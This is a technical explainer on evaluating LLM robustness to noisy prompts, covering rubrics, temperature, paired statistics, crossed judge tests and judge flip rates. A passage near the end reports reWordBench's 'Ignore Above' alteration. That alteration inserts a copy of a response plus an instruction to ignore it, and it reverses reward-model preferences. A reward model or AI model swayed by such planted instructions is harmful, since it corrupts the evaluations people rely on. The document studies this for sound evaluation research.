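Checking a response's word count or punctuation doesn't measure whether the response is useful. A 400-word list of Hawaiian dishes passes an "at least 400 words" check just as a travel plan of that length does, and a plan with an impossible drive between islands can pass a "no commas" check. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses how well a response does the task itself. If noise makes a model misread the destination, its score may not change.

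Noise can also make a response break a requirement without doing much harm to the user. A travel plan with five paragraphs instead of the required four fails the check completely, although few travellers would care. IFEval scores are therefore most informative when the checked requirement matters to the user, such as a character limit on a form.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric covers more of the content. It is a list of criteria for a good response to one request, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. Suppose a user asks for a seven-day Hawaii trip with a toddler for under $3,000:

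| Criterion | Points | Clean response | Noisy-prompt response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a plan for all seven days | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Stays within the budget | 3 | Yes | No |
| Suits a toddler | 3 | No | Yes |
| Has the traveller drive between islands | −5 | No | No |

The score is the total points for all the criteria a response meets, divided by the total of the positive points. Both responses score 7 out of 10, even though the noisy-prompt response exceeds the budget. Gains and losses can cancel out in this score, as they can in accuracy, so the evaluator should also count individual losses. The noisy-prompt response fails one of the two positive criteria that the clean response met, so the equivalent of the attack success rate is 1 ÷ 2 = 50%. The evaluator should separately count faults that appear only in the noisy-prompt response.

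Yes-or-no criteria are also easier to apply than finer grades. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark students' science answers. Its marks matched the experts' 76% of the time with two categories and 57% with five. Chance agreement is more likely with two categories, but a measure that corrects for it was also higher with two (0.51) than with five (0.34).

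### Using one rubric for both prompts

If noise hasn't changed the request, a rubric written for the clean prompt also applies to the noisy one. The evaluator writes the rubric before seeing any responses, then gives the judge the clean prompt, the rubric and one response at a time, without saying which prompt produced the response. As with a reward model, the judge never reads the noisy prompt.

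Medical benchmarks already contain suitable rubrics. HealthBench has 5,000 health questions and more than 57,000 criteria, about 11 per question. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), clinicians wrote 86% of these criteria for a specific question, and the other 14% come from a set of 34 that many questions share. Criteria written for one question are more likely to reveal that a typo changed an important detail, such as a drug or a dose.

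A rubric can be reused for a noisy prompt only if the facts behind its criteria stay the same. *GAPS* (2025), a test of clinical advice, presents each question in a clean form and at three levels of worse wording, while keeping its medical terms, values and units equivalent. But even the lightest level can lose information. It allows "kidneys not great" in place of reduced eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. If a criterion requires a lower drug dose because of a particular eGFR, a model given only the vague phrase may reasonably request the test result first.

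*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reused HealthBench rubrics after rewriting prompts to mislead the models. Two physicians first removed criteria without a clear pass or fail, such as conciseness, which left 192 of 200 cases with usable rubrics. The same filtering would help a noise test. One kind of rewriting added something physiologically impossible to the prompt. A good response should point this out, but the original rubric may have no criterion for it.

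Rubric criteria can be faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model judge to check the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The judge flagged 29.6% of criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% for being misaligned or too rigid, though these rates depended on which model did the checking. Both faults would distort a noise test. If one criterion requires both a budget and a daily schedule, a response that loses one gets the same score as a response that loses both. A rigid criterion such as "recommends Maui" fails an equally good plan for a week on Kauai, so it measures whether the recommendation stayed the same rather than whether the response stayed as good.

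The judge's verdicts may also depend too little on the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the responses, so the verdicts should have reversed too. They reversed for only 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. A judge that gives the same verdict regardless of the criterion could make almost any model look robust.

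### How rubric scores respond to damaged responses

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested whether rubric scores fall when a response gets worse. They took responses that judges had already scored on HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, and damaged them by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting text at random, or adding irrelevant material. The prompts stayed the same, so the test measures how well the scoring detects damage, not how well models handle typos.

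Reversing statements lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing one sentence in a 20-sentence response would lower the score by about 0.02 on HealthBench and 0.03 on WildBench. The drop would be that small even if the sentence said which medicine to avoid, which is another reason to count individual losses as well as the total.

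Irrelevant material had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. This is a problem for noise tests, because a model given a garbled prompt may respond to several interpretations of it. Its response to a misspelled travel request could surround a good plan for Hawaii with advice about other places and still meet every positive criterion.

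As with similarity measures, an evaluator can test a rubric on a few deliberately damaged responses before relying on it. If adding a page of unrelated advice doesn't lower the score, the rubric needs a criterion that subtracts points for irrelevant material. If naming the wrong island doesn't lower the score, either the rubric lacks a criterion for the destination or the judge is not applying it.

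## Separating the effect of noise from ordinary variation

An evaluator who compares one response to a clean prompt with one response to the same prompt with typos measures the effect of the typos plus any difference that would have appeared without them.

### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token at random. Suppose a plan could start on Maui or on Kauai, and the model gives these options 60% and 40%:

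| Temperature | Maui | Kauai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work for T = 0, which by convention means always taking the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a single draw can change the whole plan, because everything after "Kauai" has to fit that choice.

TrustGen set the temperature to 0 to try to avoid this variation. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran on platforms that imposed a higher temperature, so TrustGen gave them no open-ended score, arguing that a model's consistency can't be assessed accurately if identical prompts produce different responses. But it scored six of the nine on its image-caption test, so ordinary variation may account for some of their low tie rates on that test.

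### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

Responses can still vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers as they calculate, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where this changed a word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, which is the number of requests that a computer processes together. One model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these setups. More precise arithmetic removed almost all of the variation.

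Outputs vary mainly because batch size changes with server load, according to Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users of a commercial model can't control the batch size. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the label for a model's response to a harmful request changed between runs, for example from refusal to compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

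Engineers can make a server perfectly repeatable, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has drawbacks. Even then, the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of typos from ordinary variation, because a noisy prompt is a different input. Suppose the model gives Maui a probability of 50.1% and Kauai 49.9%. A typo could shift the probabilities just enough to put Kauai first, and the Kauai plan may be equally good. On a repeatable server, the clean prompt would produce the same Maui plan every time, so the evaluator would see no variation without typos and would attribute all of the difference to them. Always taking the top token hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

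Changing the temperature also changes the model's behaviour. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so its accuracy rises to 75%. Accuracy also varies more from question to question, and drawing more answers per question doesn't reduce that variation. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. A robustness test should use the temperature that users will get.

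### Measuring the clean–clean baseline

The alternative is to measure ordinary variation and subtract it. The evaluator sends the clean prompt twice and the noisy prompt once, all at the same temperature. The judge compares the two clean responses, then compares one of them with the noisy-prompt response. This works at any temperature above 0, so TrustGen could have used it for the nine models it left out.

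In an invented test of 400 prompts, the judge calls 72% of the clean–clean pairs a tie and 65% of the clean–noisy pairs:

| | Clean–noisy tie | Clean–noisy not a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean–clean tie | 228 | 60 | 288 |
| Clean–clean not a tie | 32 | 80 | 112 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The tie rate was 72% when both responses came from clean prompts and 65% when one came from a noisy prompt, so the noise lowered it by 7 percentage points. TrustGen's method would report only the 65%, which could make it seem that noise affected 35% of responses.

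Those 7 points could still be luck, since another 400 prompts would give a somewhat different result. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. To calculate it, the evaluator gives each prompt a value of 1 if it tied only in the clean–clean comparison, −1 if it tied only in the clean–noisy comparison, and 0 otherwise:

average = (60 − 32) ÷ 400 = 0.07

variance = (60 + 32) ÷ 400 − 0.07² = 0.225

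standard error = √(0.225 ÷ 400) = 0.024

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which here gives a range of about 2.4 to 11.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be small or fairly large.

This calculation is paired, meaning it compares results prompt by prompt. An evaluator who knew only the two tie rates would have to treat them as coming from separate samples, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from 0.6 to 13.4. Pairing helps because some prompts tend to produce ties with or without noise, and those ties don't affect the difference. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and it should work especially well when the same model answers both times.

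Detecting small effects requires many more prompts. With the same amount of disagreement between the two comparisons, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 2,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

The evaluator still needs wins minus losses to find out whether noise made the responses worse. Suppose the noisy-prompt response wins 14% of the clean–noisy comparisons and loses 21%. The evaluator doesn't have to subtract a baseline from this 7-point deficit, because two responses to the same clean prompt are equally likely to win if their order is random. The standard error is 2.9 points, so an interval of two standard errors on either side of the deficit runs from 1.2 to 12.8 points.

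With a third clean response, the evaluator can test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model when no real difference exists. To apply this test here, the evaluator would replace the noisy-prompt response with the third clean response and repeat the analysis. If the interval often excludes zero when different clean responses fill this role, the script or the error estimate is wrong.

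### Comparing sets of responses

With more responses, an evaluator can test for an effect on a single prompt. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw several responses to the original prompt and the same number to the altered one. They calculate the cosine similarity of every original–original pair and every original–altered pair, then measure the distance between the two sets of similarities.

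The evaluator uses a permutation test to check whether the distance between the clean and noisy-prompt responses is larger than chance would produce. Suppose there are ten responses of each kind. The evaluator shuffles all 20, splits them into two random groups of ten, and recalculates the distance. If noise has no effect, the original distance should be typical of the shuffled ones. Suppose that 19 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original. The p-value, which is roughly the chance of a distance at least this large if noise has no effect, is (1 + 19) ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.02. Shuffling reuses the same 20 responses, so it requires no further calls to the model.

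Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question by telling models to act in various roles. For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave distances of 0.20 to 0.25, and the test could not distinguish any of them from ordinary variation. The "comedian" role gave a distance of 0.32, which the test could distinguish. Someone who assumed that an unaffected model would score zero might take a distance of 0.2 as a real effect. Like other measures based on similarity, the test doesn't show whether the responses got better or worse.

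Testing many kinds of noise also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests each of TrustGen's 14 perturbations separately and counts p-values below 0.05 as effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%, assuming the tests are independent and no perturbation has an effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0036 here. They note that the stricter threshold requires more responses to detect the same effect.

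### Several noisy versions of one prompt

If an evaluator makes three noisy versions of each of the 400 prompts, the resulting 1,200 comparisons aren't independent. When a travel request is easy to understand, the model will probably handle all three noisy versions well. The three comparisons also share the same clean–clean baseline, so an unusual baseline result affects all of them.

Results that are related in this way form a cluster. If the three versions of each prompt always gave the same result, the extra 800 comparisons would add no information, and the standard error would stay at 2.4 points. Treating all 1,200 as independent would wrongly reduce it to 1.4. The simplest solution is to average the differences for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 400 averages. Miller gives a more general formula that also handles clusters of different sizes:

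clustered standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

Here n is the total number of results, and a deviation is how far one result is from the overall average. Deviations in the same direction add up before squaring, so related results increase the error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

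*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles clusters by resampling. To apply its method to the noise test, an evaluator would draw 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of a prompt together, and then calculate the difference. The evaluator would repeat both steps thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

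*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares several language models at once using a statistical model that adds a random amount to each score, with the same amount for all results in a cluster. The statistical model assumes that these amounts vary equally across the whole test. This assumption may be wrong if the versions of some prompts give nearly identical results while the versions of others don't, so the paper recommends comparing the statistical model's estimates with Miller's.

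### More responses per prompt

Drawing several responses to each version of a prompt reduces the influence of lucky and unlucky ones. For scores, Miller's formula becomes

variance of the average loss = (variance of the true loss between prompts + clean variance ÷ K + noisy variance ÷ K) ÷ n

where K is the number of responses to each version, n is the number of prompts, and the clean and noisy variances describe how much scores vary between responses to the same version. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further increases help less and less, because the variance between prompts doesn't shrink.

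*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between answers to the same question usually contributes more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Without pairing or averaging, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval's 164 coding questions to be distinguishable. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the gain on travel plans may differ.

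In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) show why one response is often too few for an open-ended task. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses per model for each prompt. One prompt contained errors, such as "Thnik of; all kindss of thing,s". The average originality score was 3.48 out of 5 with this prompt and 3.49 with the clean one. The average number of ideas fell only slightly, from 57.6 to 55.6, but some individual models changed a lot. The standard errors below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

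| Model | Ideas, clean prompt | Ideas, noisy prompt | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 34.8 | −10.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 216.0 | 149.4 | −66.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 176.6 | 179.5 | +2.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 66.5 | 114.4 | +47.9 | 12.1 |

The noisy prompt made two of these models list fewer ideas and one list more, and all three differences are much larger than their standard errors. With one response per prompt, the standard errors would be ten times as large, and none of the differences would be distinguishable from chance. The typos may not be the only cause, because the noisy prompt also left out a few words of the formatting instructions.

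If a model gives four responses to the clean prompt and four to the noisy one, the judge can compare six clean–clean pairs and 16 clean–noisy pairs. Each response appears in several pairs, so the evaluator should again calculate one difference per prompt before estimating the error.

### Judging the same text again

Some ordinary variation comes from the judge. Even at temperature 0, the nine judges in *Jagged Judges* (2026) changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts on average when the researchers repeated a question or changed it trivially. An evaluator can measure this variation by submitting the same pair of responses to the judge several times and counting how often the verdict changes.

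Averaging repeated verdicts on the same response reduces the error from the judge's inconsistency, but not the variation between responses. Judging three new responses once each therefore gives an average at least as precise as judging one response three times. Both take the same number of judge calls, although the tested model has to write more responses in the first case.

Repeating a judgment also can't remove the judge's consistent preferences. On AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether responses are safe, Messing found that differences in how strict the three judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the judge's instructions cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Adding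 two more wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

The largest of these errors affects a noise test less. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount on every response, that difference cancels when the evaluator subtracts the noisy score from the clean one. Disagreements about particular responses don't necessarily cancel. One judge may lower the score because typos led the model to drop the budget, while another may not, so using several judges is still worthwhile.

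### How much variation comes from the wording

An evaluator can also ask what share of all the variation in a model's results comes from changes to the prompt. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large if some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large if the same question is answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of four questions:

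| Question | Correct answers | Share correct | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance within a question is 0.125. The variance between the four shares is also 0.125, so the total is 0.25. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the within-question variance divided by the total, which is 50% here. In their tests, brittleness was roughly 50% for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

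These figures are upper limits. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so a wrong answer caused by ordinary variation counts as an effect of the wording. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. Running the unchanged prompt several times would help separate them. If those runs gave an average within-question variance of 0.05 in the invented example, only about 0.075 of the 0.125 within-question variance would come from the wording, and brittleness would fall from 50% to 30%.

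The same split works without labels if we use scores instead of marking answers right or wrong. Haase and colleagues attributed 36% of the variance in originality scores to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to variation between responses to the same prompt. The rest came from prompts affecting some models differently than others. But the 36% comes mostly from prompts that asked for something different, such as one telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. We can learn little from it about typos, which hardly changed the average score.

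The share of variance attributed to prompt changes also depends on whether the evaluator measures individual answers or the average score. On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance in individual answers to prompt changes, while Messing attributed only 2.7% of the variance in the average score to them. Messing tested four wordings rather than typos and stray symbols, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3% across them. Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in the average, so a high brittleness score doesn't show that noise does harm. An evaluator should report the average loss in performance beside it.

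## Testing whether noise moves the judge

Subtracting a clean–clean baseline removes the variation that would occur without noise, but not the noise's effect on the judge. For example, typos in the prompt might make the judge give lower scores to equally good responses. Testing more prompts wouldn't fix this, because the same error would affect all of them.

Noise can reach the judge through the prompt it reads or the text it scores. In TREvaL, Wang and colleagues had the reward model read the noisy prompt. The scored text can also contain noise, for example if the tested model copies a misspelled word from the prompt.

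### The crossed test

Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the noisy prompt, and y and y′ the model's responses to them. J(x, y) is the judge's score for response y when it is shown with prompt x. A simple robustness test scores y with x and y′ with x′. The crossed test also scores the two mixed pairs, y with x′ and y′ with x.

Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 to 5, and its average ratings over 100 prompts are:

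| | Clean response, y | Noisy-prompt response, y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the clean prompt, x | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Judge reads the noisy prompt, x′ | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The simple test finds a drop of 4.4 − 3.9 = 0.5. To see where the drop comes from, subtract J(x, y′) and add it back, which leaves the total unchanged:

J(x, y) − J(x′, y′) = [J(x, y) − J(x, y′)] + [J(x, y′) − J(x′, y′)]

In the first bracket, the judge reads the same prompt and only the response changes, so this is the response effect. In the second, the response stays the same and only the prompt changes, so this is the judge effect. With the invented ratings:

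0.5 = (4.4 − 4.3) + (4.3 − 3.9) = 0.1 + 0.4

So the judge accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 drop. An evaluator who ran only the simple test would attribute the whole drop to the tested model.

The judge can also hide a real loss. Suppose a typo turns "Hawaii" into something closer to "Havana", and the model plans a trip to Cuba. If the judge misreads the noisy prompt in the same way, it might give the Cuban plan 4.2, but with the clean prompt it would give the same plan perhaps 2.0. If the clean response scores 4.4, the simple test shows a drop of only 0.2, the sum of a response effect of 2.4 and a judge effect of −2.2.

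### Splitting the drop in the other order

The evaluator could instead change the prompt first and then the response:

J(x, y) − J(x′, y′) = [J(x, y) − J(x′, y)] + [J(x′, y) − J(x′, y′)]

0.5 = (4.4 − 4.2) + (4.2 − 3.9) = 0.2 + 0.3

Now the judge accounts for only 0.2 of the drop and the response for 0.3. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the noisy prompt lowers the rating of y by 0.2 and the rating of y′ by 0.4. This could happen if the noisy-prompt responses are vaguer and a garbled request makes the judge less certain that a vague plan fits it. The difference between the two judge effects, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, is called the interaction. If it were zero, both orders would give the same split.

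Averaged over the two orders, the response accounts for 0.2 points and the judge for 0.3. The first order is more useful, though, because it compares both responses against the request that the user meant to send. In that comparison, the noisy-prompt responses are 0.1 points worse. Evaluators should publish all four averages so that readers can calculate either split.

### Running the crossed test

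The crossed test takes four judge calls per prompt instead of two, but the tested model doesn't write any more responses. The evaluator calculates both effects for each prompt and estimates their errors as in the previous section. If the judge effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across the 100 prompts, its standard error is 0.1, and a 95% interval around the average of 0.4 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

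A similar test works for a judge that compares responses. The judge compares y with y′ given the clean prompt and then given the noisy one, with the responses in both orders each time. If y wins more often with the noisy prompt, the typos are affecting the comparison.

The response effect still includes any change in the judge's score caused by typos in y′. To measure that change, the evaluator can correct only the typos in y′ and score it again with the clean prompt. If the score rises, the typos had lowered it, which is fair only if they matter to the user.

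### Which prompt the judge should read

If the judge reads only the clean prompt, the judge effect disappears from the comparison. The clean prompt also states what the user wanted, so the judge can't repeat the model's misreading of "Hawaii". Xie and colleagues used this design when they had a judge grade the answers to an instruction and its ten rewrites together, but showed it only the original instruction.

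The same study shows a drawback of giving the judge only the original instruction. Two of the ten rewrites added vague wording such as "roughly" or "if applicable", and two changed the style, for example to casual chat or a legal contract. A judge that hasn't seen the casual rewrite may mark down a short, casual answer that suited it.

Clarifying questions raise a similar problem. When a model responds to a garbled prompt by asking "Did you mean Hawaii or Havana?", that sensible question looks foolish to a judge that sees only the clean prompt. A company that monitors real conversations has only the prompts that users typed, so its judge has to read the noisy versions. The company therefore needs to know how the noise affects the scores.

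For most robustness tests, the clean prompt is the better one to show the judge once the noisy prompt has passed the meaning check. The evaluator can score clarifying questions separately and run the crossed test on a sample to measure how much the choice of prompt affects the scores.

Hiding the noisy prompts doesn't fix other problems with the judge's instructions. Xie and colleagues told their judge that even subtle differences between answers must lead to different scores. A judge that followed this instruction would find some instability in any set of answers that differed slightly. For example, eleven different whole-number scores have a standard deviation of at least 3.2 points, even if the answers are almost equally good.

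### Measuring how often and in which direction verdicts change

When a judge gives verdicts such as "safe" or "unsafe", the evaluator can calculate a flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when only noise is added. For ratings, the mean absolute deviation gives the average size of the change, regardless of direction. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used both measures to test changes to the judge's own prompt, such as listing the grades in a different order.

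Neither measure shows whether scores tend to go up or down. Suppose noise changes 20 of 100 ratings by one point each:

| Changes | Flip rate | Mean absolute deviation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings rise and 10 fall | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| All 20 ratings fall | 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Noise makes the tested model look less robust on average only if it tends to lower the judge's scores. Changes that average out still matter to anyone who relies on individual scores. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that rate edited images, therefore tested both whether ratings changed by more than they do when the same judge rates the same image again and whether the changes leaned in one direction. A sticker that covered at most 4% of the picture changed ratings more than any other visual alteration in the study.

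### Adding noise to the text being judged

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tests what happens when the judged text itself is noisy. Its benchmark, FABLE, has 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. The judge reads a response and decides whether it supports the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues treat "neither" as a neutral verdict and either of the other two verdicts as a finding of bias.

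They added five kinds of noise to the responses:

- typos
- informal spellings, stretched vowels and fillers such as "lol"
- missing punctuation and capitals
- the same informal spellings with particles such as "lah" instead of "lol"
- a combination of the first three

The test compares each judge's verdicts on the noisy text with its own verdicts on the clean text. Judges differ even on clean text, so comparing them all with one judge's verdicts would mix those differences with the effect of the noise. The test measures how consistent a judge is, not whether its verdicts are correct.

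The table shows results at an intensity of 0.3, where intensity sets how likely each change is. Its last three columns show how many verdicts changed under combined noise.

| Judge | Flip rate, typos | Flip rate, combined | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | From one person to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 28 | 38 | 13 |
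| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 178 | 19 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 288 | 0 | 183 |

Across the four judges, 530 verdicts changed from neutral to biased and only 79 changed the other way. The two weakest judges produced 466 of the 530 changes. For Gemma and GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions was small enough to be due to chance.

The result for Llama is solid. Ryu and colleagues repeated the combined test with three more random draws of the noise. Each time, 253 to 288 verdicts changed from neutral to biased, and at most four changed the other way. The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions, repeated with different pairs of names. Neutral-to-biased changes outnumbered the reverse on 41 of those questions and tied on the other, so the result doesn't come from a few odd questions.

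Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to call it neutral, while a single readable fragment may be enough to make it pick a person. Another possible explanation for Llama's verdicts is that it defaults to the second person when a text is hard to read. Of its 288 new findings of bias, 258 favoured the second person, whom it already chose about twice as often as the first on clean text. Swapping the order of the names would help to separate the two explanations.

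Ryu and colleagues consider an intensity of 0.3 the closest to real writing, citing research in which about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling. At this setting, typos alone changed 27% of words, close to that figure. Combined noise changed 47%, so the highest flip rates in the table come from text messier than those text messages.

### Why one-directional errors don't average out

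Errors that go in both directions partly cancel in the average. If each of Llama's 288 changes between neutral and biased had been equally likely to go either way, they would typically have changed the number of biased responses by about √288, or 17, which is 0.4% of the 3,822 responses. With four times as many responses, the typical error would fall to 0.2%.

But all 288 changes went in the same direction, raising the share of responses that Llama labeled biased by 7.5 percentage points, from about 45% to 52%. A larger sample would measure this increase more precisely but would not shrink it. Qwen3-8B's changes went in both directions and partly cancelled, leaving an increase of 4.2 points. Gemma's share rose by 0.4 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.3.

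If a judge is equally strict on clean and noisy text, its strictness cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. But Llama's error appears only on noisy text, so it remains after the subtraction and looks like an effect of noise on the tested model.

Ryu and colleagues corrupted only the response and left the context, the question and the names of the two options clean. Most robustness tests put the noise in the prompt, and these flip rates don't measure how a noisy prompt affects the judge. They are more relevant to judges that rate people's own writing, or responses that copy noise from the prompt.

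Deng and colleagues tested a language model as a grader by altering students' answers and checking its grades against existing labels. Typos and scanning errors made the grades less accurate, while paraphrasing and added hyphens had little effect on accuracy or improved it slightly. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most, but some replacements changed the meaning of the answer, so the model was sometimes right to change its grade.

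### Noise and reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on items that each have a prompt, a better response and a worse one. It measured how often a model ranked the better response higher, before and after altering the items in 28 ways. Most alterations changed the prompt and both responses, so the results don't show whether the changes to the prompt or to the responses affected the model.

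A few alterations changed only the prompt. One, called "Ignore Above", starts the prompt with a copy of the better response, followed by an instruction to ignore it and then the real request. The table compares it with keyboard typos, which put one wrong letter in each of 30% of the words in the prompt and both responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy before and after keyboard typos | Accuracy before and after "Ignore Above" |
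|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 82% | 92% → 58% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85% → 84% | 87% → 44% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% → 81% | 71% → 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% → 66% | 79% → 64% |

Typos reduced the Skywork model's accuracy by 17 points and increased QRM's by 6. With "Ignore Above", URM's accuracy fell below chance. Changing the prompt alone can therefore reverse a reward model's preferences, though few users would write such a prompt. People do paste long texts above their requests, but those texts don't usually contain one of the responses the judge will score.

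Accuracy on clean items was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that give numerical scores, and the one that was most accurate on clean items no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 alterations. An evaluator who plans to use a reward model on noisy text should choose it by its accuracy on noisy text.

Ranking accuracy also misses any part of the judge effect that is the same for both responses. In the invented crossed test, y outscored y′ by 0.1 with the clean prompt and by 0.3 with the noisy one. A ranking test would find no change, even though the noisy prompt lowered both scores. Wu and colleagues also found that some alterations changed the scores drastically while barely affecting ranking accuracy. Those changes would affect a test like TREvaL, which compares scores for different prompts.

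Training can make a reward model steadier. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the responses in their training data and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × (score of the original response − score of the paraphrase)²

The number α sets how heavily the penalty counts. On ordinary chat items, a reward model trained with the penalty was less accurate than a normally trained one on the original items (90.5% versus 93.6%) but more accurate on the altered ones (82.6% versus 78.3%). Although the training included only paraphrases, the model also became steadier under other kinds of alterations.

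### How often verdicts change without noise

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. *Jagged Judges* measured this for nine recent models on tasks such as deciding whether a response is safe. It recorded a baseline verdict on each item, then repeated the identical question ten times. It then asked the question ten more times, each time with a different string of 64 random letters and digits in the judge's instructions. A label around each string contained an instruction to ignore it.

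| Judge | Verdict changed on an identical repeat | Verdict changed with a random string |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% |

Averaged over all nine judges, verdicts changed in 4.9% of identical repeats and 6.8% of trials with a random string. Ordinary variation could account for almost three-quarters of the changes in the random-string trials. For Grok-4.1 Reasoning, the string made almost no difference.

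A random string is a useful control for a noise test because it changes the judge's input without changing the request or making it harder to read. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on identical repeats, 7% with a random string and 15% with the noisy prompt. The rise from 5% to 7% could come from any meaningless change to the input, while the further rise to 15% is more likely to come from the typos.

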